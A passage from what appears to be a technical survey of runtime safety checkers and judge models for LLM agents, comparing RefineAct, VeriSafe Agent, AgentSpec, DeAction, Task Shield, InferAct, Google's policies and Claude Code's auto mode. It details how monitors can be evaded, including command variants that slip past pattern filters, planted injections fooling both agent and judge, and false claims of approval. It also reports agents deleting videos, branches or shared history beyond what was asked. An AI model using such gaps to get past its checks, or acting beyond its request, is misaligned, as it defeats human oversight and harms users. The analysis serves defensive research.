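The check returns one of four verdicts. "Approved" lets the action run. "Approved with Constraints" means the action is valid but needs confirmation, because its step has a constraint or its input matched a consent pattern. "Revision Required" applies to an unmet precondition or a premature final answer, and "Action Rejected" applies to a forbidden pattern. In Batole and colleagues' experiments, RefineAct sent back 292 of 1,081 proposals for revision and rejected only 10, so most of its interventions were for steps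 taken out of order or tasks declared finished too early.

### The same transfer with $800 in the account

In the worked example, the agent proposes the transfer first, and RefineAct blocks it because `balance_known(B)` is not yet in the set. The agent checks the balance and proposes the transfer again, and RefineAct asks for confirmation. This works if the account holds $1,340. Suppose instead that it holds $800, and that the agent behaves sensibly after seeing this:

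| Agent proposes | Facts in the set | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `transfer_money` | none | Revision Required: check the balance first |
| `check_balance` | none | Approved; the bank returns $800 |
| Final answer: "The balance is too low" | `balance_known(B)` | Revision Required: `transfer_complete` is missing |
| `transfer_money` | `balance_known(B)` | Approved with Constraints |

The plan never compares `B` with 1000. The transfer requires only that the balance be known, and $800 is a known balance, so the rules allow the transfer if the user confirms it. The confirmation request contains the exact call and the reason for asking. It doesn't have to mention the balance, and a user who assumes that the system has already checked the condition may well approve.

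The final-answer check makes this worse. The agent should finish by reporting that the balance is too low, but RefineAct rejects this answer and looks for a tool that would establish `transfer_complete`. The only one in the plan is `transfer_money`. If the agent keeps trying to finish, RefineAct gives more forceful feedback and tells it to call a specific tool, which pushes the agent towards the mistake the layer was supposed to prevent. If the agent still doesn't call the tool by the last retry, RefineAct ends the task without a payment and explains which requirement was unmet.

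To repair the plan, the transfer's precondition would need to include both `balance_known(B)` and `B > 1000`, and the checker would have to fill in `B` from the bank's reply. The plan would also need a second way to finish when the balance is too low. VeriSafe Agent's restaurant rules have such an ending in R₃, the "do nothing" branch. RefineAct's plan is a single sequence of steps with one final postcondition, and the published algorithm has no step that reads values from a tool's output.

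RefineAct constructs a confirmation step, including an approval that covers only the current call, and inserts it into the agent's record. Batole and colleagues don't describe what happens if the user says no. In a real deployment, the layer would also have to wait for the user's answer and treat a refusal as a rejection.

### Where the record and the patterns fail

The set of satisfied postconditions is supposed to describe the world, but RefineAct updates it when it approves an action, before anyone knows whether the action worked. If the bank's server is down and `check_balance` returns an error, `balance_known(B)` is still in the set, and the transfer becomes ready. If the transfer itself fails, `transfer_complete` is in the set, and the agent can report success. The paper is inconsistent about when to update the set. Its general rule records the postcondition after approval, while its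 example adds the fact after the balance check "executes successfully". The example's version is better, and such a layer should also check the tool's output for errors.

The algorithm also never removes a fact from its set. In a smart home, "door unlocked" would stay in the set after a later action locked the door.

RefineAct finds the matching step by tool name, and the published lookup doesn't compare the proposed arguments with the planned ones. Implemented literally, it would count a transfer of $5,000 to Bob as step 2 as soon as the balance was known. The user could notice the amount and the name when asked to confirm, but a step without a constraint has no such protection. The algorithm also doesn't specify a verdict for a repeated transfer, because once step 2 is completed, no `transfer_money` step is ready or blocked.

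The paper also does not specify what happens when the agent calls a tool that appears nowhere in the plan. It describes how steps are sorted only for "actions present in the refined plan". An unplanned action would probably run, because "Approved" requires that all preconditions hold and that there be no constraints or risky patterns, and an unplanned action has no preconditions to violate. The project page by Batole and colleagues links to a lightweight implementation and describes the full one as still in preparation.

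If unplanned tools can run, an agent asked to pay Alice could close the account, unless the model had written a risky pattern for that tool. If they can't, the agent may be unable to look up Alice's account number. Progent, described above, blocks whatever its policy doesn't mention. A reasonable compromise would be to let unplanned tools run if they only read data, and to ask the user about the others.

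A plan written in advance can also block legitimate routes. If the agent learns the balance from a tool that lists all accounts, `balance_known(B)` is still missing because only `check_balance` establishes it, so RefineAct sends the agent to look up the balance again. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, describes the underlying trade-off, in which neither planning paradigm it discusses allows both complete verification before execution and open-ended planning.

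A small pilot study gives some further reason to doubt that an agent with a checker also needs a plan. *VReAct* (2026) describes a system with a separate verifier for each level of the specification, from the requirements down to individual steps. Each verifier combines deterministic rules with an optional judge model. Without verification, the agent answered none of ten questions, because every run hit a limit on steps or text. With verification and no planner, it answered eight and declined to answer the other two. Adding a planner made the results worse. The deterministic rules accounted for eight of the nine corrections. The pilot had 47 runs in all and, as *VReAct* acknowledges, mainly shows how runs end. It can't settle whether planning helps on larger tasks.

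Checking for risky patterns doesn't depend on the plan's order, but it matches text, and the same command can be written in many ways. The pattern `rm -rf /` does not occur in `rm -fr /` or `rm -r -f /`, which do the same thing, or in `find / -delete`, which has much the same effect. RefineAct would also reject `rm -rf /tmp/build` outright, though it is a routine command to delete temporary files, because the full path of any folder begins with a slash and the command therefore contains the pattern.

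The same problem affects the re-enactment of the Replit incident in Batole and colleagues' paper, where the pattern `DROP` stops an agent from deleting two database tables. `DELETE FROM users` would empty a table without matching the pattern. `drop table users` would also escape it if the matching is case-sensitive, because databases accept commands in either case. The pattern also matches `DROP INDEX`, which removes an aid to searching but no customer data.

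Even the pattern in the bank example has a flaw. It is supposed to ensure that every transfer needs consent by looking for the word "transfer" in the input to `transfer_money`, but the word doesn't appear if the input contains only a recipient and an amount. The flaw is easy to overlook because the constraint on step 2 would still trigger the request for confirmation. A checker that parsed the command and looked at the operation and its target would avoid most of these errors, but it would need a separate parser for each kind of input.

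### VeriSafe Agent's soft and hard checks

VeriSafe Agent checks actions without a reference plan. It relies on the app's report, described above, of how a tap would change the variables in the agent's rules. It then re-evaluates the conditions that contain those variables, and the tap takes effect only if it passes.

VeriSafe Agent can detect wrong arguments. *VeriSafe Agent* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides on the system, gives the example of a user who wants to fly from Seoul to Hong Kong on 4 November and return on the 9th. The agent selects the 11th as the return date. VeriSafe Agent reports that it should be the 9th, and the agent corrects the date well before reaching the booking button.

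A condition can also be false when the agent has made no mistake. Lee and colleagues give the example of an agent buying three apples in an app by adding them one at a time. The specification requires a quantity of three, so the condition would still be false after the first and second taps. If every false condition blocked the action, the agent could never add the first apple. But if VeriSafe Agent ignored false conditions until the final step, it would not catch the wrong return date until the agent tried to book.

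Lee and colleagues therefore use two levels of checking. The soft check runs at every update and looks at single conditions. If one is false, VeriSafe Agent undoes its update of the variables and warns the agent, describing the value it expected. If the agent proposes the same action again, it goes through. An agent buying apples can therefore repeat a tap that brings it only partway to the right quantity. If each wrong quantity leads to a new warning, the agent needs five proposals to make three taps, because it has to propose each of the first two twice.

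The hard check runs at critical actions, those meant to achieve an objective in the specification, such as `Reserve`. All the conditions in the corresponding rule must hold. If the agent tries to order with two apples in the basket, VeriSafe Agent blocks the order and lists the unmet conditions. Proposing the same action again doesn't override the block. Unlike RefineAct's check, this one is fail-closed, so one wrong condition in the specification can halt the whole task, as Lee and colleagues concede.

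Lee and colleagues changed the agent's prompt so that it decides which actions are critical and flags them, but this makes the hard check depend on the agent it is supposed to control. If the agent misunderstands what a button does, it may leave out the flag, and a purchase would then get only the soft check, which lets it through on the second attempt. The developers could remove this dependence by marking the critical buttons in the code they already attach to the buttons that matter.

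Developers can also reduce needless warnings by choosing when to report a change. For a delivery address, Lee and colleagues recommend checking when the agent submits the complete form, not after it fills in each field. VeriSafe Agent avoids RefineAct's error of recording an action as successful once it is approved, because the app reports a successful booking only after the server replies. But it has a problem similar to that of the unplanned tool. If the developers have attached no code to a button, tapping it changes no variable, so the checker has nothing to evaluate.

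### Numerical limits and prerequisites

A program can reliably check the condition lost in RefineAct's example, a balance above $1,000, but a language model sometimes fails to. Nguyen's *VerAct* studies constraints of this type, such as medication limits, financial thresholds and steps that must come before others. It uses two layers, in which a language model proposes each action and a logic checker verifies that the action is safe.

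Across 28,080 episodes with four language models, VerAct succeeded 80.1% of the time and violated no constraints. Guardrails based on code generation succeeded 15.4% of the time. When Nguyen had language models verify their own actions, performance fell by 41%. Confusion about time accounted for 62.9% of the errors and faulty arithmetic for 33.5%.

If a checker evaluates every action against correct rules and an accurate record, no violation can get through, so the reported absence of violations mainly confirms that the checker worked as designed. The success rate is more informative, since a checker that blocked every action would also have no violations. About one episode in five still failed. The errors in self-verification are a good reason to have a program check dates and sums, but they provide little evidence about constraints that are hard to express as numbers or sequences, such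 as "keep the email polite".

### Rules written by hand

Someone still has to supply the rules, and the traditional answer is that a person writes them. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a small language for this purpose. Their example is a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son and regularly receives money, but the user may also know other people called Bob. This rule covers the danger:

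```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is an event, here a proposed transfer. The exclamation mark means "not", so the rule applies if the recipient isn't a family member, and the agent then has to ask the user. A rule can instead stop the agent, run a predefined action, or tell the agent about the violation and have it plan a corrective action. The difficult part is `is_to_family_member`, a Python function that someone has to write and that needs a reliable list of family members' accounts.

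The conditions in an AgentSpec rule describe what is dangerous, and an action that triggers no rule runs, so the check misses any danger the rule author forgot. Progent's rules describe what is allowed, so it wrongly rejects legitimate actions that the rule author forgot to include.

AgentSpec's functions receive the user's instruction and the history of the run, including what the tools returned, so they can test the condition that RefineAct's plan left out. For the transfer to Alice, an author could write:

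```
rule @require_balance
trigger Transfer
check !observed_balance_above(1000)
enforce llm_self_examine
end
```

If the agent hasn't looked up the balance, or if the balance is $800, the function returns false, the rule applies, and the agent has to reconsider. A single rule enforces both the order of the steps and the amount. But it makes sense only for this one instruction, and users won't write Python before each request to an assistant. Batole and colleagues similarly object that hand-written rules demand expertise and don't adapt to new tasks. These rules are better suited to an organisation's standing policies, such as which transfers always need approval.

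Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules in three domains. For code, they gave an agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, and the agent tried to run code in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these programs. The researchers, acting as the user, inspected the flagged programs and allowed 58 as harmless. These included all 24 programs flagged for unsafe deserialisation, a way of loading stored objects that can run hidden code, because those programs loaded only data that they had defined themselves. In two categories the rules flagged nothing, because the agent's code didn't contain the fault the instruction asked for. Overall, Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec intercepted over 90% of the risky code.

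In the second domain, household tasks for a robot, the rules prevented every hazardous action in the test. Without them, the agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the category. One rule stops the robot from pouring liquid onto anything that isn't on a list of objects that may get wet, so it can water a houseplant but can't pour water on a laptop. That rule alone covered 96 dangerous situations. With the rules in place, the share of harmless tasks that the robot completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In the third domain, self-driving cars, the vehicles obeyed the traffic rules in all test scenarios. Evaluating the rules' conditions took less than three milliseconds on average for the coding agent and the robot.

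These results show that the language can express useful rules and that the software enforces them. They are weaker evidence of protection against unforeseen dangers, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the test. Some of the conditions are also rough. For example, one rule flags programs that contact an unapproved website and also print something, without checking whether the printed text came from the website. Wang and colleagues consider this sufficient as an initial safeguard but note that tracking the flow of data would be more accurate.

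OpenAI's o1 model also wrote rules from a few examples, which removes much of the labour. Its rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the robot, the paper gives a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 71.0%, meaning that nearly all the actions the rules stopped were dangerous, but they missed more than a quarter of the dangerous ones. But elsewhere the paper describes the 95.6% as the share of risky cases stopped, which would be the recall, so the number of misses is uncertain.

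Some of the model's rules were too narrow. A rule protecting important system files covered only the files named in the examples, and a rule about what may go on a stove did not classify a kettle full of wine as unsafe to heat. A speed limit for fog and rain applied only in the fast lane. Other rules were too broad. Given the vague requirement not to pour liquids in ways that cause damage, the model banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water the plants. The hand-written rule for avoiding collisions adjusted the car's following distance, but the model's version made the car stop abruptly whenever an obstacle was within five metres.

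## Checking an action with a language model as judge

A logic checker can only test conditions that a program can evaluate, and for many actions nobody can write such conditions in advance. An agent that operates a desktop computer produces commands like `pyautogui.click(x=339, y=76)`, which clicks at a point on the screen. A checker can't determine from the coordinates alone which button or menu is there. Most websites and desktop programs lack the developer annotations that VeriSafe Agent relies on.

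In open-ended tasks, whether an action is acceptable can depend on what the user requested. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a constructed run in which an agent extracts the subtitles from a user's video, as requested, and then deletes the video as if tidying up. A rule against deleting files would prevent this, but it would also block every task that calls for a deletion. Other actions, such as opening an unrelated application, delay the work without breaking any plausible rule. A judge model can assess all of these cases because it compares the action with the request in ordinary language.

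### What counts as an aligned action

The checking layer that Ning and colleagues built, DeAction, works with agents that click and type on a screen. Under their definition, an action is aligned if it meets three conditions:

- The agent takes it in service of the user's instruction, and not of some other directive, such as one that an attacker has planted on a web page.
- It has no unauthorised or undesired consequences.
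- It could reasonably be part of the work of completing the task, even if only indirectly.

The condition on consequences resembles the constraints *C* in the formal definition, except that nobody lists them, so the judge has to infer, for example, that a person who wants subtitles also wants to keep the video. The condition on contributing is a weak version of the goal *G*. It doesn't require the action to be efficient or to succeed, so an agent that opens the wrong menu while looking for a feature is still aligned.

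The condition about whose instruction the agent follows has no counterpart in (*G*, *C*), because it concerns the cause of an action rather than the resulting state. If the agent clicks on an advertisement because a pop-up told it to, the action counts as misaligned even if the advertisement is harmless. This is a sensible early warning, since an agent that has followed one planted instruction may follow the next. But the click alone doesn't reveal its cause, and DeAction doesn't read the agent's reasoning, so it has to infer the cause from what is on the screen.

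People can apply these conditions consistently. Three annotators labelled 2,264 actions and reached a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. However, they had an advantage over DeAction because the annotation tool also showed them the screen after the action.

### DeAction's two stages

A language model first does a fast check of every proposed action. It decides whether the action is "clearly and unquestionably aligned" with the user's objective and gives a one-sentence reason. For example, opening an email program would pass if the task is to send an email. Actions that pass run immediately. The rest go to a slower step called systematic analysis, where a model writes a single answer with four parts. Ning and colleagues published an example of a failure for each part, and these examples indicate how hard each part is.

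1. *Injection analysis* looks for planted instructions in the screenshot. In one run, a document on downloading a dataset told the reader to open ten terminals. The agent had already downloaded the file, but it started opening terminals anyway. DeAction took the planted text for ordinary documentation and passed the action.
2. *Action understanding* works out what the command does. The click at (339, 76) would have opened the "Slide" menu of a presentation program, where the agent was looking for a way to make a summary slide. DeAction read it as a click on "Window" and rejected it.
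3. *Outcome prediction* covers effects that aren't visible yet. An agent that was supposed to align some text selected the whole document and clicked on the toolbar. DeAction predicted a change of formatting, but the click would have opened the print dialog.
4. *Misalignment analysis* combines these findings and compares them with the user's objective. A user wanted a copy of a code repository, and the agent was about to close a file-manager window that it didn't need. DeAction described the click and its effect correctly, but rejected it because the open window might have been useful.

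Mistakes in the early parts carry over into the later ones. DeAction misidentified the clicked menu as "Window", and its argument that the "Window" menu has nothing to do with summary slides was sound given that mistake.

The fast check passes an action only if it obviously serves the task, whereas the prompt for the systematic analysis instructs the model to judge an action aligned unless there is evidence against it. A doubtful action therefore fails the fast check and then usually passes the analysis. This leaves the agent room to explore but also lets doubtful actions run.

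The analysis receives only the actions that the fast check flags, so it can correct the fast check's false alarms but not its misses. A designer should therefore make the fast check strict. Suppose the fast check passes a share *m*₁ of misaligned actions, and the analysis passes a share *m*₂ of those that reach it. Together they miss a share *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁)*m*₂. A good action is wrongly blocked only if both stages reject it. If the fast check flags a share *f*₁ of good actions, and the analysis rejects a share *f*₂ of those that reach it, the combined false rejection rate is *f*₁*f*₂.

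Instructions in DeAction's prompt determine some of its judgements. One instruction classifies any interaction with a pop-up advertisement as misaligned, including a click on its close button. This protects against fake close buttons, but an agent whose view is blocked by an advertisement could get stuck. Another instruction says that if the user's goal is to ask how to do something, doing it is not misaligned. An agent asked how to change the default browser might therefore change it.

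### Comparing tasks with tasks

DeAction examines an action directly. Two earlier methods turn the comparison into one between tasks.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, replace the question of whether an action is harmful with the question of whether it serves the user's task. Their system, Task Shield, uses a language model to extract every instruction from the user's messages, including implicit and nested ones, and stores them in a set *T*ᵤ. It does the same with the agent's messages, its tool calls and the outputs of its tools. For each instruction *e* from these other sources and each user instruction *t*, the model gives a score *c*(*e*, *t*) between 0 and 1 for how much *e* contributes to *t*. The instruction counts as misaligned if

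Σ *c*(*e*, *t*) = 0, summed over all *t* in *T*ᵤ.

If the user asks for a dentist appointment, looking up the dentist's phone number contributes to that request and scores above zero. If a web page contains a hidden instruction to send the user's notes to Alice, the instruction contributes to nothing in *T*ᵤ, and Task Shield blocks the corresponding call. The model scores each instruction in the context of the conversation because some requests depend on what a tool returns. When a user says "complete my to-do list" and the list contains an electricity bill, paying the bill contributes to the request. An attacker who can add an item to the list could get that item approved for the same reason.

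A more basic weakness of the sum is that no score can be negative. Suppose *T*ᵤ contains "get the application working" and "change nothing without my permission". Deleting a database to clear an error might score 0.3 on the first instruction and 0 on the second, which it violates, so the total is 0.3 and the action passes. Task Shield thus tests whether an action is relevant to the goal but does not enforce the user's prohibitions. The lists of permitted calls in Conseca and Progent can express prohibitions but not the goal.

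*Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) describes a method called InferAct. A language model reads the agent's actions so far and their results, but not the user's request, and writes down the task that the agent seems to be carrying out. A model then compares this inferred task with the actual one. In the paper's shopping example, the user wanted blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches, and the agent was about to buy custom-sized ones. Hiding the request in the first step serves the same purpose as hiding it from a model that translates a formal specification back into English.

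InferAct checks whether completing the inferred task would also fulfil the user's task, not the reverse. For example, buying a grey vanity bench with metal legs fulfils a request for a vanity bench, but buying just any vanity bench doesn't fulfil a request for a grey one. If this check fails and the agent may be only partway through, InferAct uses another prompt to check whether the agent is making correct progress.

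Taken literally, this test does not check anything the agent does beyond the request. "Extract the subtitles and delete the video" entails "extract the subtitles", so the deletion would pass. The comparing model also receives the agent's actions and might reject the deletion anyway, but the question in its prompt doesn't require it to.

Fang and colleagues run InferAct only before actions they have listed as critical, such as clicking "Buy Now", and then alert the user, who decides. By then the agent has usually done enough for a model to infer its task, whereas a single click on a browser icon could be part of almost any task. This may partly explain why both InferAct and Task Shield did poorly when Ning and colleagues adapted them to judge individual clicks and keystrokes. In many of the tests, roughly half of their objections were unfounded.

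### Google's semantic governance policies

Companies have begun to sell judges of this kind. Google was offering its version as a preview in November 2026, according to *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026). Google's system intercepts the model's response before the agent receives it. If the response contains a tool call that fails the check, the system replaces it with a denial message, so the program that runs the tools never gets the call.

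A language model checks each call against what the user asked for and against rules that the company has written in plain English, and the call must pass both checks. In Google Cloud's examples, if a user asks for a summary of a calendar and the agent proposes sending an email, the call doesn't match the request. If a customer asks for a refund of $89 and the company forbids automated refunds above $75, issuing the refund matches the request but breaks the rule. The intent check is on by default, and Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* explains how an administrator can turn it off and rely on the company's rules alone.

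Pogorelec describes a fuller case of a finance team's agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. Its one rule lets it send unreleased quarterly results only to company addresses, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". The rule allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. The agent then reads a planning document containing a hidden instruction to delete the drafts in a folder. No rule covers deletion, but the intent check denies the call because the user never asked for drafts to be deleted.

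The judge can use only the facts it is given. For example, a rule that applies until results are public depends on their release date, so Google recommends including that date in the agent's instructions. The judge also relies on tool descriptions to determine what tools do. Google's system cuts off an individual tool's description at 750 characters, so the judge would not receive a warning that comes after that point.

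The same limit applies to permissions. Google Cloud describes a marketing agent that may not start a campaign without a manager's approval. When the user just asks the agent to start, the judge denies the call. When the user writes that a named vice-president has approved the budget, the judge allows it, because the conversation now documents an approval. The judge cannot verify the approval with the vice-president, so a user who lied would get the same result. A program that checked the company's records for the approval would be safer.

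Explicit rules would also be better for the refund limit, which only requires comparing two numbers. Judge models are more useful for conditions like "unreleased quarterly results", which depend on what a message means.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. It originally asked for permission before each of these actions, and users accepted 93% of the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode launched in March 2026 that replaces the user's approval with that of a judge model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would become the default on several plans from 14 August.

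Reading files, editing files within the project and a few other low-risk actions skip the classifier. All other actions go through two stages, much as in DeAction. In the first stage, the model answers with a single word, yes or no, and is prompted to err on the side of blocking. If this stage flags the action, the model evaluates the same input again, reasoning step by step, and only this second verdict can block the action.

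The classifier starts from more than twenty rules about what to block, such as mass deletions, sending internal data outside and switching off logging. It then checks for exceptions, such as installing software that the project already lists as a requirement, and finally checks what the user has authorised. A clear request from the user can permit an action that a rule would otherwise block. Since August, the classifier has also had "hard denies", which a request can't override. To send secrets to an outside service, for example, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

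Authorisation is a stricter standard than relevance. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern and tried to delete them. The deletion contributes to the task, so it would pass Task Shield's test. Auto mode is designed to block it, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Auto mode's prompt instructs the judge to treat everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It also instructs the judge to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order, which is the reverse of DeAction's rule about users who ask how to do something.

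Auto mode, on the other hand, begins with rules about danger, so it would probably allow a harmless but irrelevant command that DeAction is supposed to stop.

Agents that delegate work to other agents need additional checks. The classifier monitoring a subagent receives the main agent's order as if it were a user message, so everything in the order appears authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the order when the main agent issues it, while the classifier can still compare it with what the user wrote. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything the subagent did, in case a planted instruction redirected it.

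### Choosing the judge's input

The five systems give their judges quite different material:

| Judge | Input | Deliberately left out |
|---|---|---|
| DeAction | The user's request, written summaries of past steps, the current screenshot, the proposed action | Past screenshots; the agent's reasoning |
| Task Shield | The conversation so far, including tool outputs, and the instructions extracted from it | Nothing specified |
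| InferAct, inferring the task | The agent's actions and their results | The user's request |
| InferAct, comparing the tasks | The request, the inferred task, the agent's actions and their results | Nothing specified |
| Google's policies | The user's prompt, the chat history, company rules, tool descriptions, the proposed calls | Nothing specified |
| Claude Code's auto mode | The user's messages, the agent's tool calls, the rules, some facts about the code repository | The agent's own text; tool outputs |

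A judge needs to know what has already happened, but a long series of screenshots takes a lot of computation to process and is hard for current models to interpret. DeAction gives its judge written summaries instead. After each action, a model compares the screens before and after it and writes a short description of what changed. The agent carries on in the meantime, so the check doesn't have to wait. Ning and colleagues compared three kinds of history on 566 labelled actions. The judge did worst with a bare list of past actions, better with screenshots added, and best with summaries in place of the screenshots. A summary averaged 41 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while a screenshot took more than a thousand. A mistake in a summary would stay in the history for the rest of the task. The model that writes the summaries also reads the screen, so text planted there could end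 up in them.

Ning and colleagues leave out the agent's reasoning so that DeAction can work with any agent. Anthropic removes it for security, because an agent may produce text such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier", and a classifier that reads this may accept it. Anthropic also removes tool outputs, because they are the main way an attacker's text reaches an agent. If a file contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a website and the agent tries to follow it, the classifier never reads the file, but it can still reject the action because the user didn't ask for passwords to be sent anywhere.

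Anthropic tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. When it also received the agent's text and the tool outputs, it did worse on a set of overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Removing tool outputs also has a drawback. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a list or made it up. A request like "complete my to-do list" would be even harder to check, because the classifier wouldn't have the list and paying the electricity bill would look like the agent's own idea. Anthropic has since restored some context in a controlled form. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier receives the current state of the repository, and before an upload it is told whether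 the destination is public or private. These specific facts give an attacker much less opportunity to manipulate the classifier than the full text of a web page would.

DeAction can't do the same because it judges clicks. Unlike a command such as `rm video.mp4`, a click can't be understood without seeing what is on the screen, so the judge has to look at the same screen as the agent, including anything an attacker has put there.

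### Can a judge check an agent that shares its weaknesses?

A judge model is a language model like the agent, and sometimes it is the same one, as when Jia and colleagues used GPT-4o to check GPT-4o. A model that misreads an instruction when it acts may well misread it again when it judges, and text that redirects the agent may also mislead the judge. This happened with the ten terminals, where agent and judge both accepted the planted instruction as part of the documentation.

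If a judge shares the agent's weaknesses, it should do worse on errors that agents really make than on errors that researchers invent. Two comparisons suggest this. Excluding attacks, DeAction caught 66.5% of the misaligned actions in runs that Ning and colleagues collected and 72.5% in runs where they inserted an error. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of the overeager actions that Claude attempted in real sessions, but only 5.7% of artificial attempts to leak data. Neither comparison is conclusive, because the real and invented errors were also of different types, and Anthropic had only 52 real cases.

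One reply is that the judge works from different inputs. A planted instruction can't mislead a judge that never receives it, even if the judge and the agent use the same model. The judge may also have facts that the agent never looked up, such as the state of the repository.

Another reply is that judging is a narrower task than acting. The agent has to choose one action from many possible ones, with hours of accumulated text in its input, while the judge answers a single question about a single action, with a prompt devoted to that question. This reply works better for commands than for clicks, because the effects of clicks are harder to predict, as DeAction's error with the "Slide" menu shows.

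Task Shield's results partly support the replies. Under the strongest attack that Jia and colleagues tried, attackers achieved their goal in 47.7% of cases without the shield and 2.1% with it. The shield would have made little difference if GPT-4o had all the same weaknesses as a judge that it has as an agent. But the attacks were standard ones, meant to redirect an agent. An attacker who knew about the shield could also try to make the harmful action look like part of the user's task.

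The replies fail where the judge and the agent rely on the same words. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had permitted the action. For instance, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier took this to cover overwriting the project's shared history. The agent had presumably read the request the same way. Anthropic tried changing the prompt, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Withholding more of the input can't help, because both the judge and the agent need the user's message. Asking the user what the request covers would help, as would a specification that the user has reviewed.

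A more troubling case is an agent that deliberately pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic reports that it doesn't currently see this, and argues that the classifier could catch such an agent if its action broke a rule, even if its reasoning hid the goal. This assumes the classifier applies the rules faithfully, but a classifier that came from the same model as the agent might have the same goal.

There is little evidence that a judge works better when it is a different model from the agent. In the experiments by Fang and colleagues, the agent was always GPT-4 Turbo. InferAct did better with Llama-3-70B as the judge than with GPT-4 Turbo on shopping and household tasks, but worse on answering questions. Fang and colleagues attribute GPT-4 Turbo's weaker results partly to needless objections. For example, when the agent had correctly heated an apple and put it in the fridge, GPT-4 Turbo as the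 judge questioned whether the apple should have been sliced first. The agent had not made the same error, so the example doesn't show that a model overlooks its own mistakes when it acts as judge. A proper test would compare two judges of similar ability, one of them the same model as the agent, by counting how many of the agent's errors each one misses. None of these studies made that comparison.

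## What happens after a rejection

A rejection prevents one action, but the user still wants the task done. When the checker rejects the transfer to Alice because the agent hasn't looked up the balance, for example, the layer can respond in several ways:

- Blind resampling: the agent proposes another action without learning why the first one failed. Its input either stays the same or gains a bare notice that the last action was wrong.
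- Regeneration with the reason: the agent's input gains a sentence such as "The balance is not known yet".
- Naming the missing step: the feedback also contains the remedy, "Call `check_balance` first".
- Drawing several candidates: the model generates, say, four actions from the same input, and a filter discards the unsuitable ones.
- Asking the user.
- Stopping, with a report of what remains undone.

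RefineAct's feedback includes the missing step. DeAction gives the agent the written analysis that led to the rejection, and after a second rejection the agent's prompt contains both failed attempts with the analysis of each. VeriSafe Agent also gives guidance before anything goes wrong. It turns its rules into a plain-language roadmap that lists the conditions for each objective and marks those the agent has already met.

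### How often a revised action passes

Batole and colleagues report that 198 of the 292 proposals that RefineAct sent back for revision led to an approved action within three attempts, or 68%. The rate depends heavily on the type of task. The counts for each type follow from their percentages:

| Type of task | Sent back | Later approved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | 39 | 37 | 95% |
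| Data management | 77 | 60 | 78% |
| Finance | 52 | 37 | 71% |
| Communication | 20 | 11 | 55% |
| Home devices and robots | 104 | 53 | 51% |
| All | 292 | 198 | 68% |

Terminal commands are risky but simple in structure, so an agent that has skipped a step can usually find it. The preconditions for home devices describe physical states, such as whether a door is locked, and the agent often failed to find an action that would produce the required state. Home-device tasks make up 25 of the 144 in the experiment but account for more than a third of the revisions. Without them, the success rate would be 77%.

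In a typical success, the agent carries out the suggested step and then proposes its original action again. In most failures, the agent gave a final answer, RefineAct rejected it, and the agent kept declaring the task finished until the retries ran out. Batole and colleagues count these answers as premature, but some may have been right, like the $800 balance above.

Ning and colleagues report that DeAction flagged 16% of the steps in live runs and that the agent corrected 78% of the flagged steps. One revision was enough for 62% of the flagged steps, and another 16% took two. The second revision therefore corrected only about 41% of the steps that the first left unresolved, which were evidently harder. The retry limit was three, but the first two revisions account for the whole 78%, so either a third revision almost never helped or the limit included the original proposal.

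Corrections were somewhat more frequent on tasks with planted instructions (83%) than on ordinary ones (76%). Ning and colleagues explain that once DeAction has identified the planted text, feedback about it usually works. When an agent has misunderstood its task, there is no planted text for it to ignore.

All these rates count an action as corrected when the checker that rejected the first version passes a later one. The new action may be better, or it may have a fault that the checker can't detect. Some of the rejected actions were also fine, so the "correction" replaced a good action with a different one.

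### Whether the reason helps

An agent that gets feedback also gets another attempt, and the attempt alone may account for any improvement. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) separated the two effects using puzzles that a program can check perfectly. GPT-4, now an old model, had up to 15 rounds to solve each puzzle. In some conditions it received its earlier attempts with varying amounts of feedback. In the blind conditions it received only the original prompt each time, with no record of its earlier attempts.

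| Puzzle | Single answer | Told only "wrong" | First error named | All errors named | Blind, 15 tries | Blind, 25 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 (arithmetic) | 5% | 36% | 38% | not tested | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 40% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

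Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from having enough guesses and a reliable verifier, and that the content of the feedback mattered little. Their figures support this for three of the four kinds of puzzle. With 100 puzzles of each kind, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

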